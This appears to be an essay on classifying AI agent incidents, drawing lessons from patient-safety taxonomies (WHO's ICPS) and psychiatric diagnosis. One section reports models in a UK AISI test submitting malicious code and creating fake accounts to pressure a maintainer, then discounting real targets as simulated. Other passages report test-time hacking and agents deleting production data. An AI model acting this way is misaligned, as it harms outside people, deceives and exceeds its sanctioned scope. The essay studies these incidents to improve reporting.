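Ezell and colleagues designed their proposal specifically for agents. They distinguish three kinds of cause, and one incident can involve all three. System factors include training data and the developer's standing instructions. Contextual factors include unclear tasks, faulty tools and malicious text on a web page. Cognitive errors are observable lapses in how the agent takes in information, interprets it, decides or acts, and calling them cognitive does not imply that the agent thinks like a person.

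They then work out what evidence an investigator would need to test each possible cause. Some of it is too sensitive to publish, so they separate what a report should contain from what developers and deployers (the organisations that put the agent into use) should keep for investigators.

| Kind of information | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that are relevant and not sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, with times and identifiers |
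| System | The exact model and system version, and links to public documentation | Details of training and testing, and a log of changes between versions |
| Tools | Each tool's name and version, what it lets the agent do, and what access it requires | The agent's calls, how it gained access, any errors, and the state of the tool before and after |

For serious incidents, they also want investigators to be able to rerun the same version of the system. Investigators could then test a suspected cause by changing it, as Ma and colleagues did with failed benchmark runs.

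### Why facts are more useful than labels

Researchers can reclassify an incident under another taxonomy if they have the facts, but they can't recover those facts from a label. For example, Wang and colleagues classify an incident in which a coding agent in Cursor deleted a production database in nine seconds as "no timely intervention". The same category includes an Apple AI notification that announced the winner of a darts championship before the final had taken place.

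According to public reports on the deletion, the agent used an access token that someone had issued for managing internet domains, but the token also allowed it to delete production data. From this, a coder using the scheme of Ezell and colleagues could record excessive access to tools, an engineer could conclude that tokens need narrower permissions, and a future researcher could apply a category that nobody has thought of yet.

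Recording facts also requires some agreed definitions. If a form had a field for "permissions", one person might enter what the owner meant the token to do and another what it technically allowed, and the gap between the two was the problem in this incident. The choice of fields also limits what later coders can discover, because they cannot recover details that nobody recorded. Ezell and colleagues add that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its actions, so even a complete log can be misleading.

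Sharing facts would not make coders agree, either. The three experts who labelled the MP-Bench runs could read every step and still often disagreed. But because the runs are still available, other researchers can investigate why.

### One test incident in two accounts

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, found that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations outside the test. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer did not accept the code. The models were being tested rather than used in ordinary deployment, but the case is useful because two organisations have published accounts of the same behaviour.

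Counts for the UK AISI cybertesting incident differ because the reports use different denominators. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs across several models, or 8%. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or 21%. According to Bot Mutiny's news report *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), UK AISI also counted 19 separate actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. All these figures can be correct, and an incident database might well record the whole incident as a single entry.

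In August, UK AISI called the affair a security incident and attributed it partly to its own "evaluation design choices and specific configurations", according to The Record. UK AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off some safety filters. Cyber Daily reported two further causes: a configuration error had left the tasks with no apparent solution, and the testers had not told the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people). Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that UK AISI did not yet know when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

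UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026) adds a cause within the model. It defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting its limits. The technical report by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, describes simulated replications of the test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other providers showed similar but less marked results.

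The attacks in those situations are evidence against the idea that the model mistook real people for part of the test. They don't rule it out, because a model's answer to a direct question may differ from what it assumed during the attack.

Anthropic also uses the term "unsanctioned actions" to mean actions beyond the intended scope of the evaluation. It notes that internet access was on and that the safeguards it uses for general-release models were off. But it also calls the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", a phrase that Bot Mutiny quotes.

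These terms are compatible because they describe different things. "Security incident" describes what the event meant for the institute, "dishonesty" the conduct, and "alignment failure" a cause. Test design and alignment can both be causes, since either a closed network or a better-behaved model would probably have protected the maintainer. A database that allowed only one cause per incident would have to omit one of them.

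The two organisations seem to disagree about why later models behave better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that one credits improved training and the other credits the models' awareness of being tested. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, its good behaviour is much weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. For bad behaviour, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating it as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. This is in effect a classification rule, and a team that excused such behaviour would report fewer alignment failures from the same transcripts.

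Organizations define "incident" differently. In October, UK AISI described the event as a serious incident that had caused no real-world harm. The OECD classifies an event that could plausibly have caused harm but did not as a hazard, while the AI Incident Database counts near harms as incidents. The same event could therefore be correctly recorded as a hazard under one definition and an incident under the other.

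Anthropic's handling of other incidents shows why it helps to keep transcripts. In July, the company reported that its models had hacked three organisations during tests with an outside evaluator. It described this as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, according to Forkast. Anthropic then assessed the models' alignment and found biased reasoning by Mythos 5, although it could not trace this to a single root cause in training. A record containing only the original description would have omitted the biased reasoning.

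### Why organisations withhold records

McGregor hoped that companies and governments would contribute to a shared network of incident data, but they largely have not. Companies know the most about their own failures, but a written account of a harm and its causes can become evidence against them in court. This risk has grown as American courts apply product liability law to software. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a social media addiction case, with about two thousand other lawsuits waiting on the outcome.

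McGregor suggests that companies collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. That could make products safer, but outsiders would learn little, because a requirement such as "ask before deleting backups" does not show what went wrong, how often, or under which permissions.

Privacy is a separate obstacle, because an agent's logs may contain a customer's emails, purchases and medical questions. Many developers therefore delete logs quickly. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers opt out of storage entirely. If a failure was discovered two months later, the evidence could already be gone. Ezell and colleagues propose keeping complete logs for an initial period, extending that period when an investigation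 requires it, and storing logs for longer where agents handle money or perform other high-risk tasks.

Separating published reports from retained records also addresses confidentiality, since investigators could examine sensitive logs without publishing them. Forkast reports that Anthropic engaged the evaluation group METR to independently review the case of the three hacked organisations. However, there is not yet a secure system for routinely sharing such records, and regulators may lack the expertise to analyse them. Confidential access also means the public must rely on the investigators' conclusions, so Ezell and colleagues want investigators to release part of the data or report regularly on trends.

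The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already require reports of the most serious or safety-critical incidents. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define terms such as "failure mode", "hazard" and "safety incident" and create a path to federal reporting, starting with voluntary measures.

McGregor recommends that governments begin with security incidents, label them clearly as such, and broaden the collection later. Governments have long shared information about software vulnerabilities, which is less contentious than collecting evidence of harm that could be used in lawsuits. However, such a collection would be unrepresentative, which is a drawback for research. Many of the incidents that Wang and colleagues studied involved no attacker and no unsafe instruction, and happened because the agent misread an ordinary request. The Mythos 5 case would qualify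 as a security incident, but the case of the agent that deleted 15 years of family photographs while tidying a desktop probably would not.

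## What shared classification achieved in patient safety

Medicine has classified its failures for much longer than AI researchers have classified those of agents, and its findings were just as hard to combine. Two large studies, one in Australia and one in the US states of Utah and Colorado, examined patients treated in hospital in 1992. They had similar sample sizes and ostensibly the same method, in which nurses screened patients' records and doctors reviewed the ones the nurses picked out. The Australian study found an adverse event, meaning harm that resulted from health care, in 16.6% of admissions, compared with 2.9% in the American study. According to *Milestones in Australia's journey to high-quality care*, the Australian government at first questioned the 16.6% figure.

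*A comparison of iatrogenic injury studies in Australia and the USA I* (Thomas, Studdert and colleagues, 2000) found five differences between the two procedures.

| | Australia | Utah and Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Link to an earlier admission | Nurses passed on any record with such a link | Time limits applied, depending on age |
| Confidence that care caused the harm | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
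| Doctors reviewing each record | Two | One |
| Events counted | All those associated with the admission | Only those needed for an annual rate |
| Kinds of event | Included some that the American study left out | Narrower |

Two teams could use all the same category names and still differ in most of these ways. When Thomas and colleagues analysed the Australian data by the American rules, the Australian rate came to 10.6% and the American rate to 3.2%. This reduced the ratio between the two rates from nearly six to about three. The researchers concluded that either care was worse in Australia or the records and the reviewers' behaviour differed.

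*A Comparison of Iatrogenic Injury Studies in Australia and the USA II* (Runciman, Webb and colleagues, 2000) investigated the rest of the gap by sorting the adverse events from both studies into the same 98 categories and comparing their severity.

| Outcome | Australia, share of admissions | Utah and Colorado, share of admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Major disability | 1.7% | 1.7% |
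| Minor disability | 8.4% | 1.3% |

Almost all of the remaining gap was therefore in minor harm. The two studies had statistically similar rates in 38 categories, which contained 67% of the American events but only 28% of the Australian ones. In another 33 categories, the Australian study had seven times as many events. Runciman, Webb and colleagues suspect that the two countries had different thresholds for admitting and discharging patients, and that the American reviewers were less inclined to record certain problems as adverse events. They found no definite difference in the quality of care.

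Researchers needed the shared categories to see that the two studies found similar rates of serious harm but different rates of minor harm. The two overall rates still differed. The comparison also required access to both sets of data and the cooperation of both teams. Nobody has done the same for the agent studies that report such different leading failures.

### How WHO built a common framework

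At the time, patient safety had no agreed definitions for its basic terms. Runciman, Hibbert and colleagues (2009), in *Towards an International Classification for Patient Safety*, cite a survey that found 17 definitions of "error" and 14 of "adverse event", and a second review that found 24 definitions of "error". Some people wrote "near miss" and others "close call" for the same thing, while "medical error" could cover honest mistakes, deliberate rule-breaking and system failures. Several organisations had also built their own classifications. Sherman, Castro and colleagues, in a companion paper also titled *Towards an International Classification for Patient Safety*, write that the mix of methods and definitions made it difficult, if not impossible, to combine data from different sources.

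The World Health Organization (WHO) took up the problem in 2005 and assembled a drafting group with experts in patient safety, classification theory, health informatics, law, medicine and consumer advocacy. The group based its work on existing classifications, including an American one, an Australian one, the English health service's reporting system and a Dutch scheme for root causes. Most teams that study agent failures have instead set existing lists aside. Starting from existing schemes probably made agreement easier, though Sherman and colleagues disclose that some members had ties to the schemes the group used. All of those schemes came from rich countries, while WHO wanted a framework for every country.

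The group tested its draft in a Delphi survey, in which experts comment in rounds and the organisers revise the proposal in between. *Towards an International Classification for Patient Safety* (Thomson, Lewalle and colleagues, 2009) reports that 253 experts answered the first round and 30% of them, about 76, answered the second. In the first round, 14% thought that at least one major class was missing, although most of them in fact wanted extra concepts inside the existing classes. Respondents also wanted a clearer account of the classification's purpose. The second round was more positive, but those who answered both rounds may have been more sympathetic to begin with. The group still made significant changes afterwards.

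The group published its framework before field tests had checked whether two experts would give the same incident the same label. A Delphi survey can't establish that, because it measures whether experts find a scheme acceptable.

The result was the International Classification for Patient Safety (ICPS), with ten major classes and about 600 concepts. The classes include the type of incident, the factors that contributed to it, how it was detected, what happened to the patient and what the organisation did to reduce the risk. The group agreed on definitions for 48 key concepts. WHO's *Conceptual Framework for the International Classification for Patient Safety* (2009) states that the ICPS is "not yet a complete classification" and describes it as a framework to which existing classifications can relate. The ICPS is closer to a shared ontology than to a shared taxonomy, because it specifies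 how the classes connect. For example, contributing factors come before an incident, which must be detected before anyone can limit the damage.

The definitions themselves are useful. Runciman, Hibbert and colleagues separate four situations that reports had often run together.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reportable circumstance | Significant potential for harm, but no incident | Staff bring a broken defibrillator to an emergency and turn out not to need it |
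| Near miss | An incident that did not reach the patient | Staff connect a unit of blood to the wrong patient's line but notice before the infusion starts |
| No harm incident | An incident that reached the patient without discernible harm | The patient receives the blood, which happens to be compatible |
| Harmful incident, or adverse event | An incident that harmed the patient | The patient dies from a reaction to the wrong blood |

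If one hospital reports 50 near misses and another reports 50 adverse events, they can at least tell that they are counting different things. AI incident catalogues have no common scale for making that distinction.

The framework is weaker on incident types. WHO gives the example of a patient who gets up at night and falls while taking warfarin, a drug that prevents clots but makes bleeding more dangerous. If the patient is unharmed, the incident type is "patient accident – fall". If staff find the patient on the floor the next morning and cannot wake them, the type is likely to be "clinical management", and the fall becomes a contributing factor. The incident type therefore depends on the outcome. If patients at two hospitals fall equally often, the hospital whose patients are hurt less could record more falls.

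### How the framework worked on hospital records

de Feijter, de Grave and colleagues (2012), in *A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals*, used the 13 ICPS incident types to compare three sources of information at a Dutch hospital with 700 beds. They had 736 incident reports from staff, 235 complaints from patients and 44 cases of avoidable harm that a committee had found in the records of patients who had died. Every case fitted at least one type, and some fitted two or three, which gave 1,282 classified items.

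One researcher did most of the coding, after discussing 300 cases with a colleague until they agreed. The colleague then coded a random 10% sample, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.73. This covers only the main category of each case, because Cohen's kappa assumes one label per case. Nobody measured whether the two would have added the same second and third labels.

The three sources gave very different pictures of the same hospital.

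| Subcategory | Staff reports | Complaints | Reviews of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis or assessment | 0.8% | 9.7% | 16% |
| Procedure or treatment | 7.7% | 20.0% | 40% |

Rude or inconsiderate behaviour made up 22.2% of the items from complaints and 0.3% of those from staff reports. This difference is unsurprising, since staff seldom report their own rudeness. The scarcity of diagnostic errors in the staff reports is more worrying. De Feijter and colleagues suggest that doctors may see no point in reporting a wrong diagnosis they already know about, or may not learn of it until much later.

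Combining the three sources would hide most of this contrast. Staff reports supplied about 70% of the items, so diagnostic problems would make up less than 4% of the combined total. If each source had equal weight, the figure would be about 9%. As with Li and colleagues' research papers and GitHub reports, a common classification revealed the contrast only because the researchers kept the sources separate.

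McElroy, Woods and colleagues (2016), in *Applying the WHO conceptual framework for the International Classification for Patient Safety*, tried the ICPS on liver and kidney transplants at an American hospital. After each operation, they asked the staff involved to describe any safety problems in a web survey. The 320 responses contained 227 incidents, most commonly problems with staffing and organisation. Many of the 227 incidents could have been classified under more than one heading.

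Delays were especially hard to classify because a surgeon's late arrival could be the incident, a cause of a rushed safety check or the outcome of an earlier scheduling problem. The ICPS had no code for distraction, although 23 responses mentioned pagers or phones going off during surgery. It also had no code for blood vessels used as grafts. The researchers put these grafts under "blood/blood products" to keep them apart from machinery, though they acknowledged that "medical device/equipment" would also have applied.

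They wrote these decisions into a codebook. Another hospital could make different decisions, also say it was using the ICPS, and get counts that don't match. The two studies already differ on a basic rule. McElroy and colleagues took the classification to require exactly one type per incident, while de Feijter and colleagues allowed several, as WHO does. Runciman, Hibbert and colleagues would assign a sedative overdose from a wrongly set pump to both medication and equipment. Under McElroy's rule, a coder would have to choose one. Other users have adapted the framework more openly. *Using the WHO International Classification of Patient Safety Framework* (2019) describes a modified version for 500 Australian coroners' findings.

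### How well coders agree about medical incidents

The transplant study also shows how much training a shared framework can need. Two doctors agreed on 93% of codes in a pilot, but when a team of six used the refined codebook, they agreed on only 53%. After each coder received individual feedback and the researchers revised the codebook again, the six agreed on 76% of codes in a new set of responses. These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement. As with MAST, training and better definitions may both have contributed to the improvement.

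| Study | What coders decided | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| de Feijter and colleagues | Main incident type, out of 13 | Kappa 0.73 |
| Gaal and colleagues, general practice | Whether an incident had occurred | Kappa 0.582 |
| | Type of incident | Kappa 0.642 |
| | Severity of harm | Kappa 0.634 |
| | First cause recorded | Kappa 0.736 |
| Smits and colleagues, emergency departments | Main category of cause | Kappa 0.70 |
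| | Subcategory of cause | Kappa 0.63 |
| | Number of root causes | Kappa 0.45 |
| McElroy and colleagues | Incidents, after training | 76% |
| | Contributing factors | 26% |

A more recent Australian study, *Co-worker unprofessional behaviour and patient safety risks*, also reports agreement of 0.73 for the main incident type, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.61 to 0.85. Medical coders therefore reach about the same agreement as the better agent studies. Li and colleagues, for example, report 0.65 and 0.72 for their 65 failure types. After decades of classifying medical errors, coders still do not reach the near-perfect agreement that a kappa of 0.88 might lead agent researchers to expect.

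In *Prevalence and consequences of patient safety incidents in general practice* (2011), Gaal, Verstappen and colleagues reviewed the records of 1,000 Dutch patients and found 211 incidents. Three reviewers independently checked a sample of 50 records, and their kappa was lower for whether an incident had occurred than for any of the labels used to classify incidents. A typical sample of that size would contain only about ten incidents, so the kappa of 0.642 for incident type may rest on very few cases.

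Causes were even harder to count. *The nature and causes of unintended events reported at ten emergency departments* (Smits, Groenewegen and colleagues, 2009) analysed 522 events using PRISMA, a Dutch method. The analyst starts from an event and keeps asking why, which produces a tree of causes, then sorts the root causes at the bottom into 20 subcategories. The study found 845 root causes, of which 60% were human, 25% organisational and 11% technical.

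The kappa of 0.45 for the number of root causes limits what we can learn from those percentages. (It comes from a sample that also included reports from surgery and internal medicine.) Suppose a laboratory worker forgets to enter a test result. One analyst may stop there and record one human cause, while another goes on to find a confusing form and a staff shortage. They could agree on the category of every cause and still report different shares of human error. Smits and colleagues ended the tree when there was no more objective information, which is reasonable but makes the result depend on how much the interviewer found out.

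A cause's category also depends on who investigates. Nearly half of the root causes were "external", meaning outside the emergency department's control. The forgotten test result is external for the emergency department but would be internal if the laboratory investigated the same event.

McElroy and colleagues found that coders agreed so little on contributing factors because they were filling in causes from their own clinical experience. The team therefore decided to code only causes the respondent had written down. This should make coders more consistent, but it moves the judgement to the respondent, who may not know the cause or may not think to mention it.

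Difficult causes were also a problem in a later WHO project. Forster, Bernard and colleagues (2017), in *A World Health Organization field trial assessing a proposed ICD-11 framework*, asked members of a WHO advisory group to classify 45 short case descriptions by harm, cause and mode. (ICD-11 is the 11th revision of WHO's International Classification of Diseases.) Under a lenient test, which counted a concept as classifiable if more than half of the raters could assign a code, only 25 of the 45 cases were classifiable by cause and mode. The raters did well when the link between care and harm was clear, as when somebody gave the wrong drug, but struggled with cases such as pressure ulcers, which may result from poor nursing or from the patient's condition.

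### From a common format to pooled data

Sherman and colleagues doubted from the start that hospitals would widely adopt the ICPS, because changing an existing reporting system is expensive. Seven years later, McElroy and colleagues wrote that none of the many available taxonomies was widely used. *Understanding the Limits of Patient Safety Classification Systems* describes how several still coexist in 2026. *Health Information Technology–Related Loss of Central Surveillance Data*, a case report about a heart intensive care unit, classified one incident under five frameworks. The ICPS described broadly what happened, and the others covered matters such as the technical failure and the working conditions.

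WHO followed its classification of some 600 concepts with the *Minimal Information Model User Guide*, which offers a simple tool for recording the minimum information people need to learn from an incident. Many countries had no national reporting, and those that did struggled to extract anything practical from the mass of data. McElroy and colleagues conclude that templates of this kind can be "easily and consistently applied" to surgery. That seems optimistic, since they tested the ICPS with their own codebook and needed several rounds of revision to reach 76%.

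The United States went further in standardising reports. A 2005 law allowed hospitals to share information about errors confidentially with patient safety organisations, which analyse the information and advise the hospitals. A federal agency then published the Common Formats, a set of standard definitions and forms, so that these organisations could also contribute data to a national network of databases. The network first released data only in 2019. In a review that year, the inspector general of the US health department found that more than half of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and that nearly all of those hospitals found this valuable. The review also recommended that the network accept data in other formats. Hospitals evidently benefited from reporting even though little data was pooled nationally, and the common format had become one of the obstacles to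 pooling it.

England's National Reporting and Learning System, one of the schemes WHO's drafting group drew on, began in 2003 and gathered millions of reports. From 2021, the health service moved organisations to a successor, Learn from Patient Safety Events, and it closed the old system in 2024. The new service records physical and psychological harm separately, whereas the old one used a single scale. NHS England also paused its regular statistics during the changeover. If the two series are joined, it is hard to distinguish changes in safety from changes in the reporting form. Better categories can therefore make trends harder to measure, at least for some years, unless hospitals report a sample of incidents under both systems.

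WHO's *Patient safety incident reporting and learning systems* (2020) describes the use of incident reports for true learning as "still work in progress". It reports that some health services had reduced risks this way, but not on the scale or at the speed of some other high-risk industries.

### Missing reports and missing follow-up

The classifications are only partly to blame for this, because two other problems would have limited learning even if every coder had agreed. First, most incidents never reach a reporting system. de Feijter and colleagues cite an estimate that such systems capture at most 10% of incidents. HCPLive's *Adverse events in hospitals may be ten times greater than previously measured* reports an American study that found adverse events in a third of hospital admissions. The methods hospitals commonly used to track these events had missed 90% of them.

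Under-reporting makes trends very hard to interpret. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 incidents a year and staff report 10% of them, which gives 100 reports. The next year, a campaign raises the reporting rate to 15%, and the number of incidents falls to 900. The hospital now has 135 reports, 35% more than before, although it has become safer. No change to the categories would correct this. The hospital would need an independent estimate of how many incidents went unreported, for example from a review of a random sample of records.

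In general practice, the way of finding incidents probably affected the measured rate more than the definition did. In the Dutch general practice study, Gaal and colleagues found about 2,500 incidents per 100,000 consultations, using a definition that included events with no effect on the patient, such as a lost referral letter. Counting only incidents that affected the patient reduced the figure to 690, a factor of less than four. An earlier review, based mostly on reports by health professionals, had estimated between 5 and 80, and 690 is almost nine times the highest of those estimates. Other differences between the studies could explain part of that gap.

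Agent researchers avoid this problem when they work with complete traces, but not when they rely on news stories or GitHub reports.

The second problem is poor follow-up. *Adverse event reporting*, the 2005 draft guidelines from WHO's World Alliance for Patient Safety, stressed that change comes from the action people take on a report. More than a decade later, McElroy and colleagues wrote that most hospitals had no process for analysing their combined reports or acting on them. Staff who hear nothing back have less reason to report the next incident, so poor follow-up makes under-reporting worse.

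The studies of the ICPS cannot fully separate these effects. They measured whether coders could use the categories and what the categories revealed, but none compared harm to patients in hospitals with and without the shared framework. A hospital can also act on a pattern in its own reports even if no one else has adopted the same codes. In the transplant study, for example, 22 incidents involved failed or malfunctioning equipment. McElroy and colleagues suggest raising such recurring faults with the manufacturer and looking for their causes.

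## Whether shared categories fix distinctions too early

The patient safety studies suggest that shared categories help less than their designers hoped. Some critics go further and argue that a shared scheme can do harm by making a poor distinction standard before anyone has tested it.

Suppose a hospital's reporting form has a box for "user mistake" but none for a confusing screen. Staff who struggle with a confusing screen tick "user mistake" instead. At the end of the year, user mistakes top the list, so the hospital spends its safety budget on training, and researchers apply for grants to study careless data entry. The next year's reports use the same form, so the new totals seem to confirm that users are the main problem.

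In *Understanding the Limits of Patient Safety Classification Systems*, Jabin (2026) describes feedback loops of this kind, in which people keep recognising and addressing some types of incident while others stay poorly described. The article is about health care computing incidents and presents no new data, so its argument rests on its reasoning and its main example.

### One duplicate order and four possible codes

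In the example, a doctor orders a drug through a hospital's computer system. The screen's design and the pressures of the work allow the same order to go in twice. Someone notices the duplicate and corrects it before it harms the patient. Jabin lists four codes this incident might receive under different schemes, and each would probably prompt a different response.

| Code | Likely response |
|---|---|
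| Medication error | An extra check by a pharmacist |
| User's entry mistake | More training |
| Workflow issue | A change in when or where staff enter orders |
| Software design problem | A warning when someone repeats an order |

The four codes lead to different responses, which is a good reason to keep them separate under Ladkin's criterion. But all four fit the same incident, and a scheme that allowed only one code per incident would push the hospital towards a single response.

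Jabin argues that classification distorts such an incident in four ways:

- It splits an interaction between software and working habits into separate factors.
- It records the moment when someone noticed the problem and loses the events that led up to it.
- If other wards use the same settings, it counts their duplicate orders as separate incidents and hides the fault they share.
- It turns a mistake that the screen invited into a "use error", which places responsibility on the doctor.

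This view is too strong for at least two of the four limits. It holds that the limits come from classification itself and that finer categories only shift them elsewhere.

### Which limits a better scheme could remove

The easiest problem to fix is one fault going unnoticed because its reports are filed under different codes. If every report included the software version and settings, an analyst could trace duplicate orders from ten wards to one fault, whatever code each ward had used. Reports about agents need the same information, because 40 complaints about one version of a model may describe a single defect.

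A form can also preserve some of the time course if it has fields for when a fault entered the system and when someone noticed it. But dates won't capture a gradual change, such as staff slowly adopting a workaround. Bowker and Star (1999) raised this objection in a chapter on tuberculosis in *Sorting Things Out*, their study of how classification schemes develop and affect people. Davies (2001) summarises the chapter and quotes their conclusion that ignoring historical time in standards leads to "leakage".

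Interactions between factors are harder to record. A coder can tick both "software" and "workflow", but that doesn't show that the duplicate went through only because the two combined. A scheme could add a field for how the factors connect, but someone would have to decide in advance which kinds of connection to offer. Here Jabin seems right that the limit is general, since a category is useful only if it ignores most of the differences between cases.

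Free text has limits too, since a doctor who never noticed the poor screen design will leave it out of both a written account and a form. Jabin adds that using language models to sort written reports would repeat the limits of classification on a larger scale, because the models also produce categories. Their output does have those limits, but a hospital that keeps the original reports can have a model sort them again whenever the categories change, which would be slow and expensive by hand.

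### "Human error" as a category

Whether a scheme leads to blaming users depends heavily on its categories. Jabin notes that this can happen without anyone accusing them. If the categories describe what users did but not how well the software suited the task, the totals will count only users' actions.

*Behind Human Error* made a similar criticism in 1994. Woods and colleagues treat "human error" as a judgement people make after the fact, and as a reason to begin an investigation, not its conclusion. In the duplicate order, the doctor's keystrokes counted as an error only because the software accepted them. If it had merged the two orders, the same keystrokes would have had no consequence and nobody would have filed a report.

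"Tool misuse" could play the same role in studies of agents. If the refund agent follows a faulty description of the payment tool, a coder who sees only the rejected call may record tool misuse. The developer may then rewrite the agent's instructions and leave the faulty description in place. Asking separately what was responsible, as Li and colleagues do, helps only if the coder can see the description.

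### A Finnish scheme that changed

Palojoki, Saranto and colleagues (2021), in *Classification of Electronic Health Record–Related Patient Safety Incidents*, revised a set of eight categories while a Finnish university hospital was introducing a new records system. One category was for users who ignored a computer alert, and another was for users who missed a patient's latest data. Over seven rounds, clinicians and informatics experts coded reports independently, discussed their disagreements and changed the definitions. They finished with 13 main classes.

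| What the team found | What the team changed |
|---|---|
| Complex problems with data passing between systems | Several new subcategories for interface problems |
| Workflow problems that went beyond poor usability | A separate class for workflow |
| Medication incidents with no identifiable root cause | A new class for the medication section of the software |
| Work disrupted by the introduction of the new system | A class for this general situation |

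The treatment of users also changed. The final usability class covers missing or wrong alarms, alarm fatigue and trouble finding data, so a report that might once have counted as a user's failure to heed an alert could now count as a problem with the alert. This is good evidence that blaming users is a feature of particular schemes.

The revision also gives Jabin some support. The new medication class contains 89 of the 427 classified reports, second only to interface problems with 96, and it records where in the software an incident happened but not why. Palojoki and colleagues call the class a compromise. Jabin's duplicate order could easily be classified there, with its cause still unrecorded.

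The reviewers agreed on 97.7% of the 427 reports, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the figure isn't corrected for chance and comes from the team that had just revised the definitions together. It also leaves out another 74 reports that the team could not classify, mostly because they contained too little detail. Counting all of those as disagreements would lower agreement to 83%.

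A more important limitation is that one research team controlled this scheme, and no national statistics or research budgets depended on it. The Finnish work shows that people can revise new categories in a few months, as AdaMAST does automatically, but the worry is about categories becoming hard to change once many organisations use them.

### Why established categories are harder to change

Established schemes do change. The International Classification of Diseases, one of the main cases Bowker and Star study, has been revised about every ten years since the 1890s. But Bowker and Star warn that standards are hard to change and that the best one does not necessarily win. A standard may survive because it came early or because influential people chose it.

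Bowker and Star also describe an ideal classification, with consistent principles, categories that never overlap and a place for every case. None of the working classifications they examined met these conditions. Overlap between categories of agent failure is therefore normal, and a new taxonomy is unlikely to remove it.

Bowker and Star's account of the ICD contains some evidence that official data can reflect the habits of the people who fill in the forms. Studies of death certificates repeatedly found that doctors favour certain causes of death, that these preferences vary by region, and that the recorded cause often disagrees with the autopsy. They also say that people use the ICD to code cultural expectations, such as low rates of heart attack in Japan. A researcher who took those statistics at face value could confirm the expectation that shaped them.

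People may also adapt to the categories that others put them in. Bowker and Star give the example of a film with an X rating, whose director then has an incentive to make it more explicit. Similarly, if a developer repeatedly tunes an agent against a fixed list of failures, those failures may become rarer while others continue unnoticed. The falling totals would then overstate the agent's improvement.

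Adding categories to cover everything is impractical. A 1927 manual on simultaneous causes of death listed about 8,300 terms, which allowed 34 million combinations. A complete guide to them would have filled 61 volumes of 1,000 pages each. Skrisovska, Schwarz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring medical error taxonomies and human factors in simulation-based healthcare education*, warn that some schemes overwhelm health workers, who may then report fewer incidents or put them in the wrong category.

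New categories can also reveal things that older records hid. American hospitals used to include most nursing work in the price of the room. One nurse told Bowker and Star, "I am not a bed!" Nursing researchers at the University of Iowa responded to the billing practice with a standard list of 336 things nurses do, from helping patients cough to preparing them for grief, and later added more than 50 others.

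### What psychiatry gained from shared diagnoses

Psychiatry is the best test of the argument because its categories have had decades to become fixed. The American Psychiatric Association publishes the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which defines each disorder by a list of symptoms and other criteria. The third edition introduced these explicit criteria in 1980 so that clinicians would agree on diagnoses more often.

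Shared categories solved a problem of inconsistent diagnosis in psychiatry. Hyman (2010), in *The Diagnosis of Mental Disorders*, recalls that in the 1970s schizophrenia appeared to be twice as common in the United States as in Britain. American psychiatrists used the diagnosis for both short and long illnesses, while British psychiatrists used it only for long ones. DSM-III required six months of illness for the diagnosis, and the difference disappeared. Some American patients' diagnoses changed to bipolar disorder, which lithium treats effectively.

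Adopting common terms early makes findings easier to compare and faulty distinctions easier to detect. Until psychiatrists used the same definition of schizophrenia, nobody could tell whether it was more common among Americans or American psychiatrists just defined it more broadly. Similarly, if ten teams each define "planning failure" differently and coders cannot apply any of the definitions reliably, each team can blame its own wording. The definition itself becomes the obvious thing to question if all ten teams use the same one and their coders still disagree.

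A common definition can serve this purpose even if it is partly arbitrary. Hyman points out that there was no empirical basis for six months, and the ICD requires only one month. But arbitrary details affect who gets a diagnosis. One comparison of the DSM and ICD criteria found 83% agreement for a depressive episode but only 35% for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), although both were meant to identify the same patients.

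### How the diagnoses became fixed

Hyman, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, calls the DSM an "unintended epistemic prison". Most researchers knew its disorders were provisional, but grant review panels almost always required DSM criteria, and journals and drug regulators generally expected them. Few studies could therefore test whether other boundaries between disorders would work better.

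This is reification, which *On reification and natural kinds in psychiatry* (Nieweg, 2005) defines as mistaking artificial categories for natural kinds. Reification also affected treatment. Much of the lasting disability in schizophrenia comes from problems with memory and control of thought, which the DSM criteria did not mention. The US drug regulator held that it could not, on its own, recognise these problems as a target for new drugs. Government, universities and the drug industry needed a series of meetings to agree on a way forward.

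One DSM-III rule made the diagnoses look more separate than they were. Clinicians could not diagnose a disorder that was "due to another disorder", so many patients with symptoms of both depression and anxiety received only one diagnosis. When the 1987 edition removed the rule, high rates of overlap became visible. The rule is probably the clearest case of a classification producing data that seemed to support it, but its removal also shows that researchers could find and correct the mistake. The order of the tests in Beesetty's study had a similar effect, concealing failures that fitted two categories.

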